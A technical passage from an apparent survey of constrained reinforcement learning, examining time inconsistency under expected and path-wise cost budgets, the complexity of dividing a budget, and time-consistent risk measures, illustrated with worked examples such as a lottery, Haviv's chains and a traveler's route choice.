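Because m(s, a) equals c(s, a) + γE[m(s′)], the new budgets make the two sides of the inequality above equal. Each new budget is also at least m(s′), so every next state has at least one allowed action. If the starting state is random, states with higher unavoidable costs start with larger budgets. If transitions are deterministic, the rule reduces to plain subtraction.

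The accompanying theorem applies when the original budget is at least the lowest expected cost achievable from the start. In that case, any policy that takes only allowed actions will always have one available, its expected cost from any state will be at most the budget remaining there, and its cost from the start will be within the original budget. The theorem doesn't guarantee the best reward, and according to the paper, the rule may exclude some policies that meet the budget.

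The lottery shows how much this can matter. The table gives the budget that each rule assigns after a chance event.

| Rule | Haviv (discounted), chain 1 | Haviv (discounted), y | Lottery, win | Lottery, loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full budget again | 0.1125 | 0.1125 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Subtraction | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Cheapest plan plus slack | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.165 | 0.315 |
| Optimal plan plus slack | 0.2 | 0.05 | 1.02 | 0.22 |
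| Needed for the cheaper action | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Needed for the costlier action | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.4 |

(Chain 1 offers no choice, so its two needs are the same. The fourth row uses the best lottery plan that doesn't randomize.)

Both formulas solve Haviv's example because there is no slack to share. In the lottery, saving in both cases has a risk of 0.185, so the rule based on the lowest-cost plan gives each outcome 0.115 of slack. That isn't enough to squander after either one, so the person always saves and gets a satisfaction of 12. The slack would have been more useful if it had all gone to one outcome. The best plan without randomization reaches 14, and the best plan with it reaches 17.75.

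In gridworld tests with known dynamics, the loss was smaller. The rule matched the optimal solution when movement was deterministic. When movement was noisy, it earned slightly less but stayed within budget.

For larger problems, the paper's method, BCRL, learns from a fixed set of recorded data. It first estimates the lowest achievable costs, ignoring reward. It then trains a policy on the same data with randomly drawn budgets attached, so one policy works for many budgets. The tests compared BCRL with four other methods that adapt to different budgets, on 38 simulated robotics and driving tasks. Each cell below gives the average reward and then the average cost as a multiple of the budget.

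| Method | SafetyGym (21 tasks) | BulletGym (8 tasks) | MetaDrive (9 tasks) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CDT | 0.54 / 1.06 | 0.68 / 1.04 | 0.42 / 0.80 |
| CAPS | 0.36 / 0.76 | 0.57 / 0.86 | 0.38 / 0.54 |
| CCAC | 0.41 / 3.18 | 0.54 / 1.07 | −0.06 / 0.07 |
| LSPC | 0.34 / 1.10 | 0.60 / 1.01 | 0.74 / 1.24 |
| BCRL | 0.38 / 0.57 | 0.58 / 0.67 | 0.69 / 0.81 |

BCRL's average cost was within budget on all 38 tasks, and it outperformed the other four methods on 16 of them. Among methods with an average cost below 1, it had the highest average reward in each group, though only narrowly in the first two. On MetaDrive it used plain subtraction because the paper treats those tasks as deterministic.

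The theorem assumes exact values for the lowest achievable costs, but here neural networks estimate them, so the theorem doesn't guarantee these results. Individual runs also varied widely. On one button-pressing task, the average cost was 0.79 of the budget with a standard deviation of 2.10. The table also compares whole learning methods, so it doesn't show how much the budget rule alone contributed.

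A second test used about two years of ship tracks from the Singapore Strait. The agent steered one ship through the most congested fifth of the scenarios while the other ships followed their recorded paths. It received a reward of 100 for reaching its goal and incurred a cost of 1 for coming within 555 meters of another ship.

| Who steers | Rate of close encounters | Reached the goal | Average distance from the captain's path |
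| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human captains (recorded) | 30% | 100% | 0 m |
| BCRL | 26% | 88% | 52 m |
| CAPS | 23% | 73% | 87 m |
| LSPC | 17% | 23% | 252 m |
| CCAC | 11% | 0% | 371 m |

BCRL had slightly fewer close encounters than the captains, but it failed to reach the goal in 12% of runs. The methods with fewer encounters than BCRL reached the goal even less often. The other ships couldn't react to the agent, although real ones would. These figures compare the agent with human captains and don't show whether the agent stayed within a particular budget.

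### How hard it is to find the best division

Finding the best division of the remaining budget is hard mainly when the agent is not allowed to randomize. McMahan shows that even a single step of the recursion is then NP-hard. When the agent can randomize and the limits are on expected cost, linear programming finds an optimal policy in polynomial time.

The difficulty comes from the knapsack problem, in which one chooses the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. Each possible next state is an item. Its value is the expected reward gained by giving that state a larger budget, and its weight is the expected cost added. The step is NP-hard even if each next state can receive only one of two budgets.

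The lottery is a knapsack problem with two items. Saving in both cases leaves 0.115 of the limit. Squandering after a win weighs 0.095 and adds 2 units of satisfaction, while squandering after a loss weighs 0.18 and adds 9. Only the first item fits, which gives the plan worth 14. A person who may randomize can take a fraction of an item by choosing it with some probability, and taking the second item with probability 64% adds 5.75. When fractions are allowed, the problem is easy to solve by taking the items with the most value per unit of weight first. With whole items and many possible next states, no known method is fast in every case.

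McMahan's algorithm avoids this difficulty by allowing a small overrun. It assigns budgets to the next states one at a time and keeps only the running expected cost, rounded up to a multiple of some small unit. Many partial divisions then have the same rounded cost, so the algorithm compares far fewer of them. Rounding up could rule out a division that fits the budget, so the algorithm loosens the limit slightly.

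The resulting policy earns at least as much as the best policy within the budget d and costs at most d + ε. The running time is polynomial for any fixed number of constraints, and the result extends to discounted problems with no fixed end. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives an earlier algorithm that computes near-optimal deterministic policies, but it handles only one constraint.

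The overrun is unavoidable in general. With two or more budgets, even finding a deterministic policy that meets them all is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can always find one unless P = NP.

Even with a fixed rule, tracking the remaining budget enlarges the problem. A planner that stores a table of states needs an entry for every combination of state and budget. If it distinguishes 1,000 budget levels, the table is 1,000 times larger, and with two such budgets it is a million times larger. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* notes that its method's computing time depends on the size of the enlarged state space.

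### Loose limits in unlikely states

The main objection to remaining budgets is that they can become so loose in an unlikely state that the agent may do anything there. Chong and colleagues raise it with "squander or save", the lottery example, in which they leave the probability of winning as a small number ε. Suppose the plan is to save after a loss, with a bankruptcy risk of 0.2. Their formula then gives the winner a limit of

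0.3 + (0.3 − 0.2) · (1 − ε)/ε = 0.2 + 0.1/ε.

| Probability of winning | Winner's limit on bankruptcy risk |
| --- | --- |
| 1/4 | 0.6 |
| 1/8 | 1 |
| 1/11 | 1.3 |
| 1/100 | 10.2 |

A limit of 1 or more on a probability has no effect, so the winner may squander once ε is 1/8 or less. A direct calculation confirms this, since 1/8 × 1 + 7/8 × 0.2 = 0.3. Chong and colleagues instead say that squandering is optimal for ε below 1/11. At ε = 1/11 the winner's limit has risen by 1, but they seem to have left out the 0.3 the winner started with.

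Limits far above 1 arise only because the plan leaves part of the budget unused and the formula assigns all of that unused budget to an unlikely state. If the person may randomize, the best plan uses up the whole budget by sometimes squandering after a loss. The winner then has to save, and the winner's limit is 0.05 no matter how small ε is.

This doesn't fully answer the objection. If squandering after a win were worth 80 instead of 50, it would add about 53 units of satisfaction per unit of risk, compared with 50 for squandering after a loss. For small ε, the best plan would then make every winner squander, whether or not it could randomize. The probability of winning cancels out of this comparison because it scales the added satisfaction and the added risk equally. But a small probability of winning lets the plan make bankruptcy certain after a win without exceeding the overall risk limit.

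The same thing can happen with safety costs. Suppose an agent faces an emergency with probability 0.001, and the most rewarding response causes harm with a cost of 50. Planning that response adds 0.05 to the expected cost, so a budget of 0.1 can allow it. If the emergency occurs, the agent's remaining budget will permit the full 50, so replanning won't prevent the harm.

The reply is that this is correct under an expected budget, because only the total counts, as it does for the operator who runs 1,000 copies of Haviv's process. If 1,000 people squander after a win and save after a loss, 100 winners and 180 losers are expected to go bankrupt, which is within the limit of 300. Someone who finds the fate of the 100 winners unacceptable wants a separate limit for winners, and neither a limit on the overall average nor tracking the remaining budget more carefully provides one.

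Chong and colleagues accept part of this reply. They cite Denardo's textbook version of Bellman's principle, which requires the remaining decisions to be optimal for the state the agent has reached, and argue that those decisions needn't be optimal under the original constraint. But they doubt this would satisfy Haviv, and they agree that a limit that loosens after an unlikely event is a sign of a badly chosen constraint. Besides limits that must hold on every path, they suggest a separate limit in expectation for each chain that the agent's decisions can affect.

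The person in the original lottery could still reach a satisfaction of about 17.0 if winners and losers each had a separate limit of 0.3 and randomization were allowed, compared with 17.75 under the single limit. Protecting the winners would lower satisfaction only slightly in this case.

The reply also assumes that the agent knows the probabilities. If it believes that ε is 0.1 when the true value is 0.2, squandering after a win and saving after a loss has an overall risk of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36, which exceeds the limit of 0.3. The agent wouldn't notice, because it stays within the budget it assigned to each outcome. Such errors are most likely for rare events, because the agent has the least data about them.

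## Would a constraint that must hold on every path or in every state remove the problem?

A limit that must hold on every path removes the time inconsistency if the agent keeps track of what it has spent. But some problems have no policy that satisfies such a limit, and in others the agent must give up a lot of reward to satisfy it. Imposing the same limit on expected cost in every state instead doesn't stop an agent from spending its budget again and again.

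### Limits on the realized path

Haviv proposed requiring the long-run fraction of time in bad states to stay within the limit with probability one, rather than only on average over outcomes. Chong and colleagues point out that a policy satisfies this constraint at x exactly when it satisfies it in every state reachable from x. The equivalence holds because a long-run average ignores the steps already taken and a good branch can no longer offset a bad one. So if the agent finds a better continuation within the limit at a later state y, it could have planned that continuation at x.

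In the lottery example, a winner who squanders the money spends too much time broke, so a limit that must hold on every path requires every winner to save, however rare winning is. The limit can still permit more after a win than after a loss. In a variant that Chong and colleagues describe, only a winner can buy a yacht without breaking the limit.

In Haviv's example, however, no policy satisfies the new limit. Half of all paths enter chain 1, where the process spends a fraction 0.2 of its time in bad states, and the limit is 0.125. According to Chong and colleagues, Haviv noticed this but offered no solution. The limit would have to be loose enough for the worst branch that the agent can't avoid. Raising it to 0.2 would make the problem solvable, but the same limit would apply at y, where even action b leads to a fraction of only 0.1.

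The same happens in the discounted version. Chain 1 has a discounted cost of 0.18 from x, so no policy can keep every path within a budget of 0.1125. With a path budget of 0.18, the agent arrives at y with a remaining budget of 0.18/0.9 = 0.2 and takes b. This plan is consistent, but its expected cost from x is 0.135.

Chong and colleagues respond by setting separate expected limits for chains 2 and 3. They set none for chain 1 because no decision at y affects whether the process enters it. For chain 3, they take the allowance of 0.125 minus the fraction of time in bad states, count it only while the process is in chain 3, and require that the expected result not be negative. If the agent plans b, this quantity is 0.5 × (0.125 − 0.1) seen from x and 0.125 − 0.1 seen from y. The probability of reaching the chain changes the size of the result but not its sign, so b is allowed from both x and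 y.

The agent now plans b at x and takes it at y, but the process spends an expected 0.15 of its time in bad states, which the original limit was meant to prevent. The exemption for chain 1 is also risky if an earlier decision affects the chance of going there. Chong and colleagues argue that their reasoning still holds then, because the choice at y has no influence on chain 1. But if chain 1 gave a reward of 30 per step and the agent could steer toward it from x, an agent with no limit in chain 1 would go there on purpose.

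### Adding the accumulated cost to the state

Unlike a long-run average, a discounted total depends on past costs, so the agent has to remember them. Piunovskiy (2006), in *Dynamic programming in constrained Markov decision processes*, adds the remaining budget b to the state. A step that costs c changes it to (b − c)/γ, as in the subtraction rule. Written for rewards, Piunovskiy's Bellman equation is

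V(s, b) = max over actions a of { r(s, a) + γ · E[ V(s′, (b − c(s, a))/γ) ] },

with V(s, b) equal to minus infinity when b is negative.

This is an ordinary unconstrained problem, so Bellman's principle applies to the pair (s, b). With a path limit, each path has its own budget, so the agent never has to divide one budget among outcomes.

The equation also works if reward and cost have different discount factors. In the waiting example, the agent's budget b grows from 1 to 10.15 over 22 steps of waiting, which is enough for it to act at every later step. This plan earns about 80.2, compared with 80.3 for the best plan under an expected budget. The agent doesn't need to track time separately, because b already reflects how long it has waited.

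Piunovskiy applies the method to a queue with one server. If a customer arrives while the server is busy, the customer leaves and the operator pays a penalty. The operator can pay a fixed amount per step for faster service, which makes the current customer more likely to finish. The total spent on faster service must stay within a budget on every path.

If that spending isn't discounted, the best rule is to pay for faster service whenever the server is busy and the remaining budget covers it. Piunovskiy proves that no other rule is optimal, whereas the same queue with an expected budget has many optimal policies. The path limit is easy to satisfy here because the operator knows the cost of each step in advance and can always choose the slower service for free. Piunovskiy notes that path limits suit many resource allocation problems, but that other settings often have no feasible policy.

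### Limits that must hold at every moment

*Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2024) requires the accumulated cost to stay within the budget at every step, with probability one. This is the same as limiting the total if costs are never negative, but stricter if some are. For example, a car that refuels at a station has a negative fuel cost there, but it still can't use more than a full tank before it arrives.

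One method adds the accumulated cost to the state and removes every action whose immediate cost might push the total over the budget. It treats a state with no remaining actions as infinitely bad, so the agent avoids reaching one. Any standard planning or learning algorithm can solve the resulting problem.

McMahan and Zhu prove that a policy that ignores past costs can be arbitrarily worse than one that uses them, even with one state, two actions and two steps. Without a record of past costs, the agent has to avoid any action that might push the total over the budget, however large the reward.

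They also show that the agent never needs to randomize. Every action that a feasible randomized policy might take must be safe, so the agent can pick the best of these actions and earn at least as much.

### What path limits gain and lose

An agent that misjudges probabilities can exceed an expected budget. A limit that must hold on every path depends only on which outcomes are possible, so the agent breaks it only if it wrongly treats a possible outcome as impossible.

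The same feature makes path limits very restrictive when accidents are possible. If a collision costs 1, the budget is 0.5, and every available action has at least a one-in-a-million chance of a collision, then no policy satisfies the path limit. For the rover, hitting rocks would break the limit, and tunnel A may be rocky even after a clear reading, so a path limit rules out tunnel A whatever the sensor shows.

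Allowing violations with a small probability, such as 1%, makes more problems solvable but reintroduces the inconsistency. The probability of a violation is the expected value of a cost that is 1 if the total exceeds the limit and 0 otherwise. A 1% allowance is therefore a budget of 0.01 on that expected cost, which the agent again has to divide among outcomes.

Small changes in a path budget can also have large effects. In the three-state example, an agent with a budget of 0.99 can no longer spend in s0. Its best option is to spend in s1, which earns 1.8 instead of 3. Under an expected budget of 0.99, it would spend in s0 with probability 0.99 and earn 2.97.

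Finding the best policy is also harder. McMahan and Zhu prove that the problem is NP-hard even with one state and two actions, because it includes the knapsack problem. With two or more budgets, even finding a feasible policy is NP-hard. The problem is hard because the number of cost totals the agent may face can double at every step. In their tests, the exact method took about a minute on a problem with only 15 steps.

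Rounding reduces the number of totals, as in McMahan's algorithm for expected budgets. Here too, the agent earns at least the best feasible reward but may slightly exceed the budget. With an allowed overrun of 10%, the method solved 100-step problems in about 2 seconds. An agent that must not exceed the budget can plan with a slightly smaller budget, but its reward may then be much lower, for the same reason as in the three-state example with 0.99. The loss of reward was small in McMahan and Zhu's tests, which used random rewards and costs.

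### The same limit in every state

A limit on each path's discounted total cost doesn't remove the problem if the agent doesn't track the cost it has already incurred. If the agent in the three-state example gets a new path budget of 1 in each state, it still incurs cost in all three.

Another proposal requires the expected discounted cost, measured at each state the policy can reach, to be at most d. This prevents some plans from becoming infeasible later. In the lottery example, it rules out from the start any plan to squander after a win, so the winner never has to abandon one.

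Such a constraint doesn't stop an agent from respending. In the three-state example, the plan to spend in s0 and then save costs 1 from s0 and nothing from s1 or s2, so it satisfies the limit in every state. When the agent reaches s1 and solves again under the same rule, the old plan is still feasible but earns nothing from there. Spending in s1 and then saving in s2 earns 2 and also satisfies the limit in every remaining state, so the agent switches to that plan. It solves again in s2 and spends there too, which brings the total cost to 2.71 again.

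The every-state rule can't be satisfied in the discounted version of Haviv's example, where every policy costs 0.2 from chain 1.

### A planner that never settles

Limits in every state can also prevent a planning algorithm from reaching an answer. *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki, 2021) demonstrates this with four states in a row: failure, u, v and a goal. At u the agent chooses left, toward failure, or right, toward v. It moves in the chosen direction with probability p = 0.7 and in the opposite direction otherwise. At v it has no choice, and moves to the goal with probability 0.3 or back to u with probability 0.7.

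Each move reduces the agent's reward by 1, which makes going left attractive because the episode ends sooner. The undiscounted probability of eventual failure must be at most 0.85 from every state. Lee and colleagues want a policy that doesn't randomize, so that people can explain its decisions.

Policy iteration is a standard planning method that evaluates the current policy, looks for a better action in each state, and repeats. To test an action, it assumes that the agent takes the action once and then returns to the current policy. At u this gives the following failure probabilities:

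| Current policy at u | Left now, then current policy | Right now, then current policy | Next policy at u |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| right | 0.82 | 0.59 | left |
| left | 0.89 | 0.73 | right |

If the current policy is to go right, going left looks safe at 0.82 and earns more, so the algorithm switches to left. But an agent that goes left on every visit to u fails with probability 0.89, which is over the limit, so the algorithm switches back. Left then looks safe again, so the cycle never ends.

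An agent that replans while acting can make the same mistake. A plan to go left once and right on every later visit has a failure probability of 0.82, which is within the limit. Its discounted reward is −1.85 (with γ = 0.95), compared with −2.99 for always going right. But if the agent slips back to u and makes the same plan, it goes left again. Each plan is within the limit, but the agent's actual probability of failure is 0.89.

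Lee and colleagues address this by keeping a record of earlier tests. Once going left has failed a test, the algorithm never allows it again, so it settles on going right. But a learning algorithm's first estimates are often wrong, and one bad estimate could permanently rule out a good action.

They therefore apply the tests in order of how many steps ahead each one covers. The first covers failure at the next step, which doesn't depend on the policy. The second covers failure within two steps, and so on up to a chosen horizon. Because an action has to pass every test, the set of allowed actions can only shrink, so it eventually stops changing.

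In the example, the probability of failure after going left is 0.70 within one step, 0.847 within three and 0.878 within five. Going left fails the test only once the horizon reaches five steps, so a shorter horizon would allow a policy that fails 89% of the time.

Lee and colleagues also tested the new method in a gridworld with a cliff, where the agent moved as intended half the time and in a random direction otherwise. With limits around 0.8, the ordinary method kept switching policies and reported some unsafe ones as safe. The new method, with a horizon of 15 steps, settled on a policy and showed no violations.

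The new method can be too cautious, because it bans an action that fails one test even if the action would be safe under the final policy. In *Uniformly constrained reinforcement learning* (2023), Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki propose a rule that is provably stable but even more cautious. They also propose a less cautious variant, for which they give a heuristic argument and experiments.

### Limits taken from a reference policy

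Chang (2023), in *Approximate Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming with Uniform Feasibility and Optimality*, replaces the single number d with a different limit in each state. The designer chooses a reference policy, and the agent's expected discounted cost from every state must be no higher than the reference policy's cost from there. Write J(s) for that cost. Chang allows an action a in state s only if

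c(s, a) + γ · E[ J(s′) ] ≤ J(s).

Any policy that uses only allowed actions satisfies the limit in every state. Choosing among these actions is an ordinary problem without a budget, so one policy is best from every state. An agent that replans with the same allowed actions has no reason to change its plan.

In the three-state example, suppose the reference policy spends in s0 and saves afterward. Its costs from s0, s1 and s2 are 1, 0 and 0. Spending in s1 would cost 1 against a limit of 0, so the agent can't spend again.

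The result depends heavily on the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy saves in s0 and spends in s1 and s2, which costs 1.71 from s0, 1.9 from s1 and 1 from s2. A policy that spends only in s0 costs 1, earns 3 and satisfies the limit in every state. But Chang's test calculates the cost of each action as if the agent followed the reference policy afterward, so it rejects spending in s0 at a cost of 1 + 0.9 × 1.9 = 2.71. The best policy that uses only the allowed actions is then the reference policy, which earns 2.61.

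Chang acknowledges that the method gives only a lower bound on the best achievable reward. An iterative version restarts from each improved policy, but it can stop early, and it makes no progress in this example.

The restriction on actions makes the plan consistent. If the agent could use any policy within the reference costs, it would plan at s0 to spend only there. In s1, its limit would then be 1.9, and it would decide to spend in both remaining states, for a total of 2.71, exceeding the original limit of 1.71.

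### A general condition, and a gap in its proof

Osogami and Morimura (2015) give a general condition for an optimal plan to stay optimal, with one part for the objective and one for the constraint. Maximizing an expected total meets the objective part. The constraint part requires that any policy that satisfies the constraint now also satisfies it in every later state the policy can reach. Their 2012 paper gives the same condition but leaves the formal proofs to a technical report.

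The 2015 proof starts with a policy π that is not optimal in some later state y and shows that π wasn't optimal at the earlier state either. If π breaks the constraint at y, the condition implies that it already broke the constraint at the earlier state. If π is feasible at y but another feasible policy does better, a new policy π′ can follow π everywhere except from y onward, where it follows the better policy. Measured from the earlier state, π′ earns more than π, so π wasn't optimal there.

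That conclusion requires π′ to satisfy the constraint at the earlier state, which the proof does not establish. The same problem makes Bellman's swap fail under a budget.

A problem with a constraint only at the first date is a counterexample to the theorem as stated. In the three-state example, suppose the budget of 1 applies at s0 and there is no constraint afterward. Any policy that satisfies the constraint at s0 also satisfies the later constraints, because there are none, so the theorem's condition holds. The best plan at s0 is to spend there and then save, but an agent that solves the problem again in s1, where it has no constraint, will spend.

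Osogami and Morimura's formal setup applies the objective and the constraint to the same total, although they write that their results also cover separate criteria. The theorem fails in the formal setup too. Suppose an agent will choose tomorrow between a reward of 1 and a reward of 2, and a constraint that applies only today caps the expected total at 1. The agent plans today to take 1, but takes 2 tomorrow because the constraint no longer applies.

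The gap affects their practical advice. For constraints that don't meet the condition, they recommend requiring the limit in every state the agent might reach. This makes the condition hold, but the agent can still respend, as in the three-state example. Requiring the limit in every state can also leave no feasible policy. In their travel example with a limit on variance, none of the five possible policies satisfies the limit both at departure and at every later point.

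The proof works if we add the condition that any policy satisfying the constraint in every state it can reach next also satisfies it now. Suppose π is feasible at the earlier state. By the original condition, it is feasible in every next state. The new policy π′ matches π in all of them except y, where it follows another feasible policy. So π′ is feasible in every next state and, by the added condition, at the earlier state too.

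| Constraint | Satisfied now, so satisfied later? | Satisfied in all next states, so satisfied now? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected budget, same d at each replanning | no | no |
| Expected budget at the first date only | yes | no |
| Expected limit of d in every reachable state | yes | no |
| Path limit, counting costs already incurred | yes | yes |

A limit of d on expected cost in every state can meet the added condition in special cases. One is when every step costs at most (1 − γ)d, but then the discounted total can never exceed d, so the limit has no effect. Another is the lottery, where nothing has a cost until the final choice.

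Another result in the 2015 paper handles these cases correctly. Osogami and Morimura combine the objective and the constraint into a single score, which is zero for an infeasible policy and positive for a feasible one. They prove that plans stay optimal exactly when raising the score in some next states, without lowering it in any other, always raises the score now. (This treats every policy as optimal when none is feasible.) In the three-state example with a budget only at s0, switching from saving to spending in s1 raises the score there but reduces it to zero at s0. The condition therefore fails and the problem is inconsistent, although the main theorem implies that it is consistent.

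## What do results on time-consistent risk measures add?

Results on time-consistent risk measures show how an agent can rank uncertain costs without later reversing its ranking. This makes an unconstrained risk-averse objective time-consistent, apart from ties, but it is not enough when there is a budget. Expected cost already gives consistent rankings, yet a problem with an expected cost budget is still time-inconsistent because the right limit differs from state to state.

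### Consistent rankings and consistent plans

A risk measure turns an uncertain cost into one number, such as its mean, its variance or its largest possible value. A dynamic risk measure recalculates that number at every later date, using what the agent knows by then. It is time-consistent if, whenever one cost is certain to be rated no riskier than another at the next date, it is also rated no riskier now.

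Write ρ_t(X) for the risk of a total cost X at time t. For measures in which a known extra cost adds exactly its own amount to the risk, Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026), in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*, show that this definition is equivalent to

ρ_t(X) = ρ_t( ρ_{t+1}(X) ).

The agent can therefore replace an uncertain cost with its risk at the next date and get the same answer today.

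Expectation has this property because the average of the conditional averages is the overall average. In the discounted version of Haviv's example, action a costs less than action b from both x and y, so the ranking never reverses. But a budget also needs a cutoff. The cutoff of 0.1125 at x corresponds to 0.05 at y and 0.2 in chain 1, and an agent that uses 0.1125 at y instead of 0.05 takes b. Chow and Pavone likewise note that a constrained problem can be time-inconsistent even if both its objective and its constraint use time-consistent risk measures.

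Leaving aside discounting and immediate costs, if the risk is at most a fixed cutoff d in every possible next state, it is at most d now. The converse fails for the mean, because a low cost in one state can offset a high cost in another. But if the largest possible cost is at most d now, it is also at most d in every next state, so limits that must hold on every path avoid the inconsistency.

The term "time consistency" therefore has at least two meanings, and *Controlled Markov Chains with AVaR Criteria for Unbounded Costs* (2015) presents both. One concerns the ranking of costs, and the other requires an optimal policy to remain optimal in every later problem. Shapiro's definition, which Chong and colleagues quote, instead requires that optimal decisions not depend on scenarios the agent already knows cannot happen. An agent that carries its remaining budget meets the requirement on policies.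 It fails Shapiro's because its limit of 0.05 at y comes from the cost of chain 1, which the process can no longer enter.

### Risk assessed once, from the start

A static risk measure applies a single formula to the total cost, as seen from the starting state. Two common choices are the variance and the conditional value at risk (CVaR). CVaR is the average cost over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes, so CVaR at 20% is the average over the worst fifth.

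The traveler example of Osogami and Morimura shows what can go wrong with both. On the way from A to C, the traveler learns at B or B′ whether traffic is normal (probability 0.8) or busy. The drive from A to either intersection takes 10 minutes, and the drive from B′ to B takes 5. From B to C takes 50 minutes in normal traffic and 110 in busy traffic. The direct road from B′ to C takes 60 minutes in normal traffic. In busy traffic it takes 70 minutes with probability 0.8 and 150 otherwise. The traveler has five possible plans:

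| Plan | Minutes if normal | Minutes if busy | Mean | Variance | CVaR at 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A–B–C | 60 | 120 | 72.0 | 576.0 | 120 |
| A–B′–C | 70 | 80 or 160 | 75.2 | 312.9 | 96 |
| A–B′–B–C | 65 | 125 | 77.0 | 576.0 | 125 |
| A–B′, then via B if normal, direct if busy | 65 | 80 or 160 | 71.2 | 358.5 | 96 |
| A–B′, then direct if normal, via B if busy | 70 | 125 | 81.0 | 484.0 | 125 |

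Under a variance limit of 360, the plan with the lowest mean takes the direct road only if traffic is busy, while a traveler who replans at B′ always ends up on A–B′–B–C, five minutes slower than A–B–C. What rules out the direct road at B′ is its variance in busy traffic. (Osogami and Morimura print 1,124 for this variance, but their travel times give 1,024.)

No plan meets the limit both at A and at B′, because the only two plans with a variance below 360 at A take the direct road when traffic is busy.

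Variance causes trouble here because it has two parts. The first comes from the uncertainty that remains once the traveler knows the traffic, and it contributes 0.2 × 1,024, or about 205, under the best plan. The second comes from the difference between the mean times in normal and busy traffic, 65 and 96 minutes, and it contributes about 154. Taking the detour in busy traffic removes the first part because the detour's time is certain, but it raises the mean time there to 125 minutes and the second part to 576. The variance of the whole trip therefore rises from about 359 to 576.

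Loosening the limit at B′ to 1,024 when traffic is busy would keep the original plan optimal, but a plan could meet this looser limit and still violate the original one. The detour, for example, has zero variance from B′ but still brings the trip's variance above 360. With an expected cost budget, by contrast, the agent can always set limits for the next states that guarantee the original limit.

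Minimizing CVaR leads to the same detour even without a constraint. At the 20% level, two plans tie for the lowest CVaR at 96 minutes, and both take the direct road in busy traffic. Once the traveler is at B′ and knows that traffic is busy, the worst fifth of outcomes on the direct road is the 150-minute drive. The detour takes 115 minutes, so the traveler switches to it. The resulting trip has a CVaR of 125 minutes, compared with 96 for either original plan.

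Abandoning the plan can also be an improvement. In Chow and Pavone's variance example, an agent first incurs a cost of 0 or 10 with equal probability. It then pays another 10, except that after a first cost of 0 it may choose to pay 20 instead. Always paying 10 gives totals of 10 and 20, with a variance of 25. Paying 20 after a first cost of 0 makes the total 20 in both cases, with a variance of zero. If the variance limit is below 25, the agent has to plan to waste 10 whenever the first cost is 0. But once the first cost is known to be 0, neither payment has any variance, so an agent that replans pays 10. This breaks the original limit, but the total is 10 instead of 20 when the first cost is 0, and 20 as planned otherwise.

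Their CVaR example involves no choice of actions. A prospect is acceptable if the average cost over the worst two thirds of outcomes is at most zero. The following numbers fit the example. The process moves to one of two equally likely states. In the first, the cost is 10, −12 or −14 with equal probability, and in the second it is 20, −22 or −22. In either state, the worst two outcomes average −1, so the agent will accept the prospect once it gets there. But at the start, all six outcomes are possible, and the worst four are 20, 10, −12 and −14, which average 1, so the agent rejects the prospect.

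This reversal violates even a weak form of consistency. According to *A survey of time consistency of dynamic risk measures* (2016), Weber introduced separate conditions for acceptance and rejection. The acceptance condition requires an agent to accept a prospect now if it is sure to accept that prospect at the next date.

### Nested risk measures

A nested risk measure avoids such reversals by building up the assessment one step at a time. With costs Z₀, Z₁, Z₂ and so on, it has the form

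Z₀ + ρ₀( Z₁ + ρ₁( Z₂ + … ) ),

where each ρ_t assesses only the uncertainty of the next step. To calculate it, the agent starts at the end and works backward. Chow and Pavone take this construction from Ruszczyński, who proved that it always gives a time-consistent measure and that, under weak assumptions, every time-consistent measure has this form.

The one-step assessment can be the mean, CVaR, or the mean plus a multiple of the average excess above the mean. For dynamic programming, the assessment should depend only on the current state and the transition probabilities. Otherwise the agent would need its whole history to assess the risk ahead.

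In the example with six outcomes, the nested assessment from the start is −1, because it is −1 in both possible next states. The agent accepts the prospect at both dates.

In busy traffic, the whole trip takes 160 minutes in the worst fifth of outcomes on the direct road. Busy traffic is itself the worst fifth of traffic conditions, so nested CVaR at 20% is 160 minutes for any plan that takes the direct road in busy traffic. It is 125 minutes for the two plans that detour through B in busy traffic, and 120 minutes for A–B–C. The traveler therefore drives A–B–C and never has a reason to change plans.

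But this consistency makes the traveler more cautious than intended. A 160-minute trip has a probability of only 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so a traveler who meant to guard against the worst 20% of outcomes ends up guarding against the worst 4%. With three such steps in a row, the assessment can rest on the worst 0.8%. Measured from A, the chosen route has an ordinary CVaR of 120 minutes, although 96 was possible. Its mean is also slightly worse, at 72.0 minutes instead of 71.2. However, the trip never takes more than 120 minutes.

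Nesting does not always increase caution, though. In the example with six outcomes it lowers the assessed risk from 1 to −1.

A nested value is also harder to interpret, because it depends on when the agent receives information. Suppose the traveler takes A–B′–C but learns nothing about the traffic before arriving. The travel times and their probabilities stay the same, yet the nested CVaR falls from 160 to 96 minutes. Likewise, a designer who divides each time step into two may change the assessed risk without changing anything in the world. An auditor could check a static CVaR of 96 minutes against a record of total travel times, but to check a nested value, the auditor would also need to know what the traveler knew at each point.

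### Which measures are time-consistent

Requiring the risk to depend only on the distribution of the total cost, and not on when information arrives, leaves few options. Kupper and Schachermayer proved this for an infinite horizon, and Beiglböck and colleagues show that two periods are enough. Their version assumes the following:

- A cost that is never lower has no lower risk, a known extra cost adds exactly its own amount, and a cost of zero has zero risk.
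- A nonnegative cost that has a positive chance of exceeding some fixed positive amount has positive risk.
- The measure is time-consistent.
- At the start, two total costs with the same probability distribution have the same risk.
- Each period brings new randomness that is fine enough to produce any distribution.

The risk of a cost X then has to take the entropic form

(1/θ) · log E[ exp(θX) ]

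for some number θ. A positive θ gives extra weight to high costs. As θ approaches zero the formula approaches the mean, and as θ grows without limit it approaches the worst case. The theorem includes both limits. It even allows a negative θ, which describes an agent that likes risk. Requiring convexity, meaning that mixing two costs never has a higher risk than the same mixture of their separate risks, rules out negative values.

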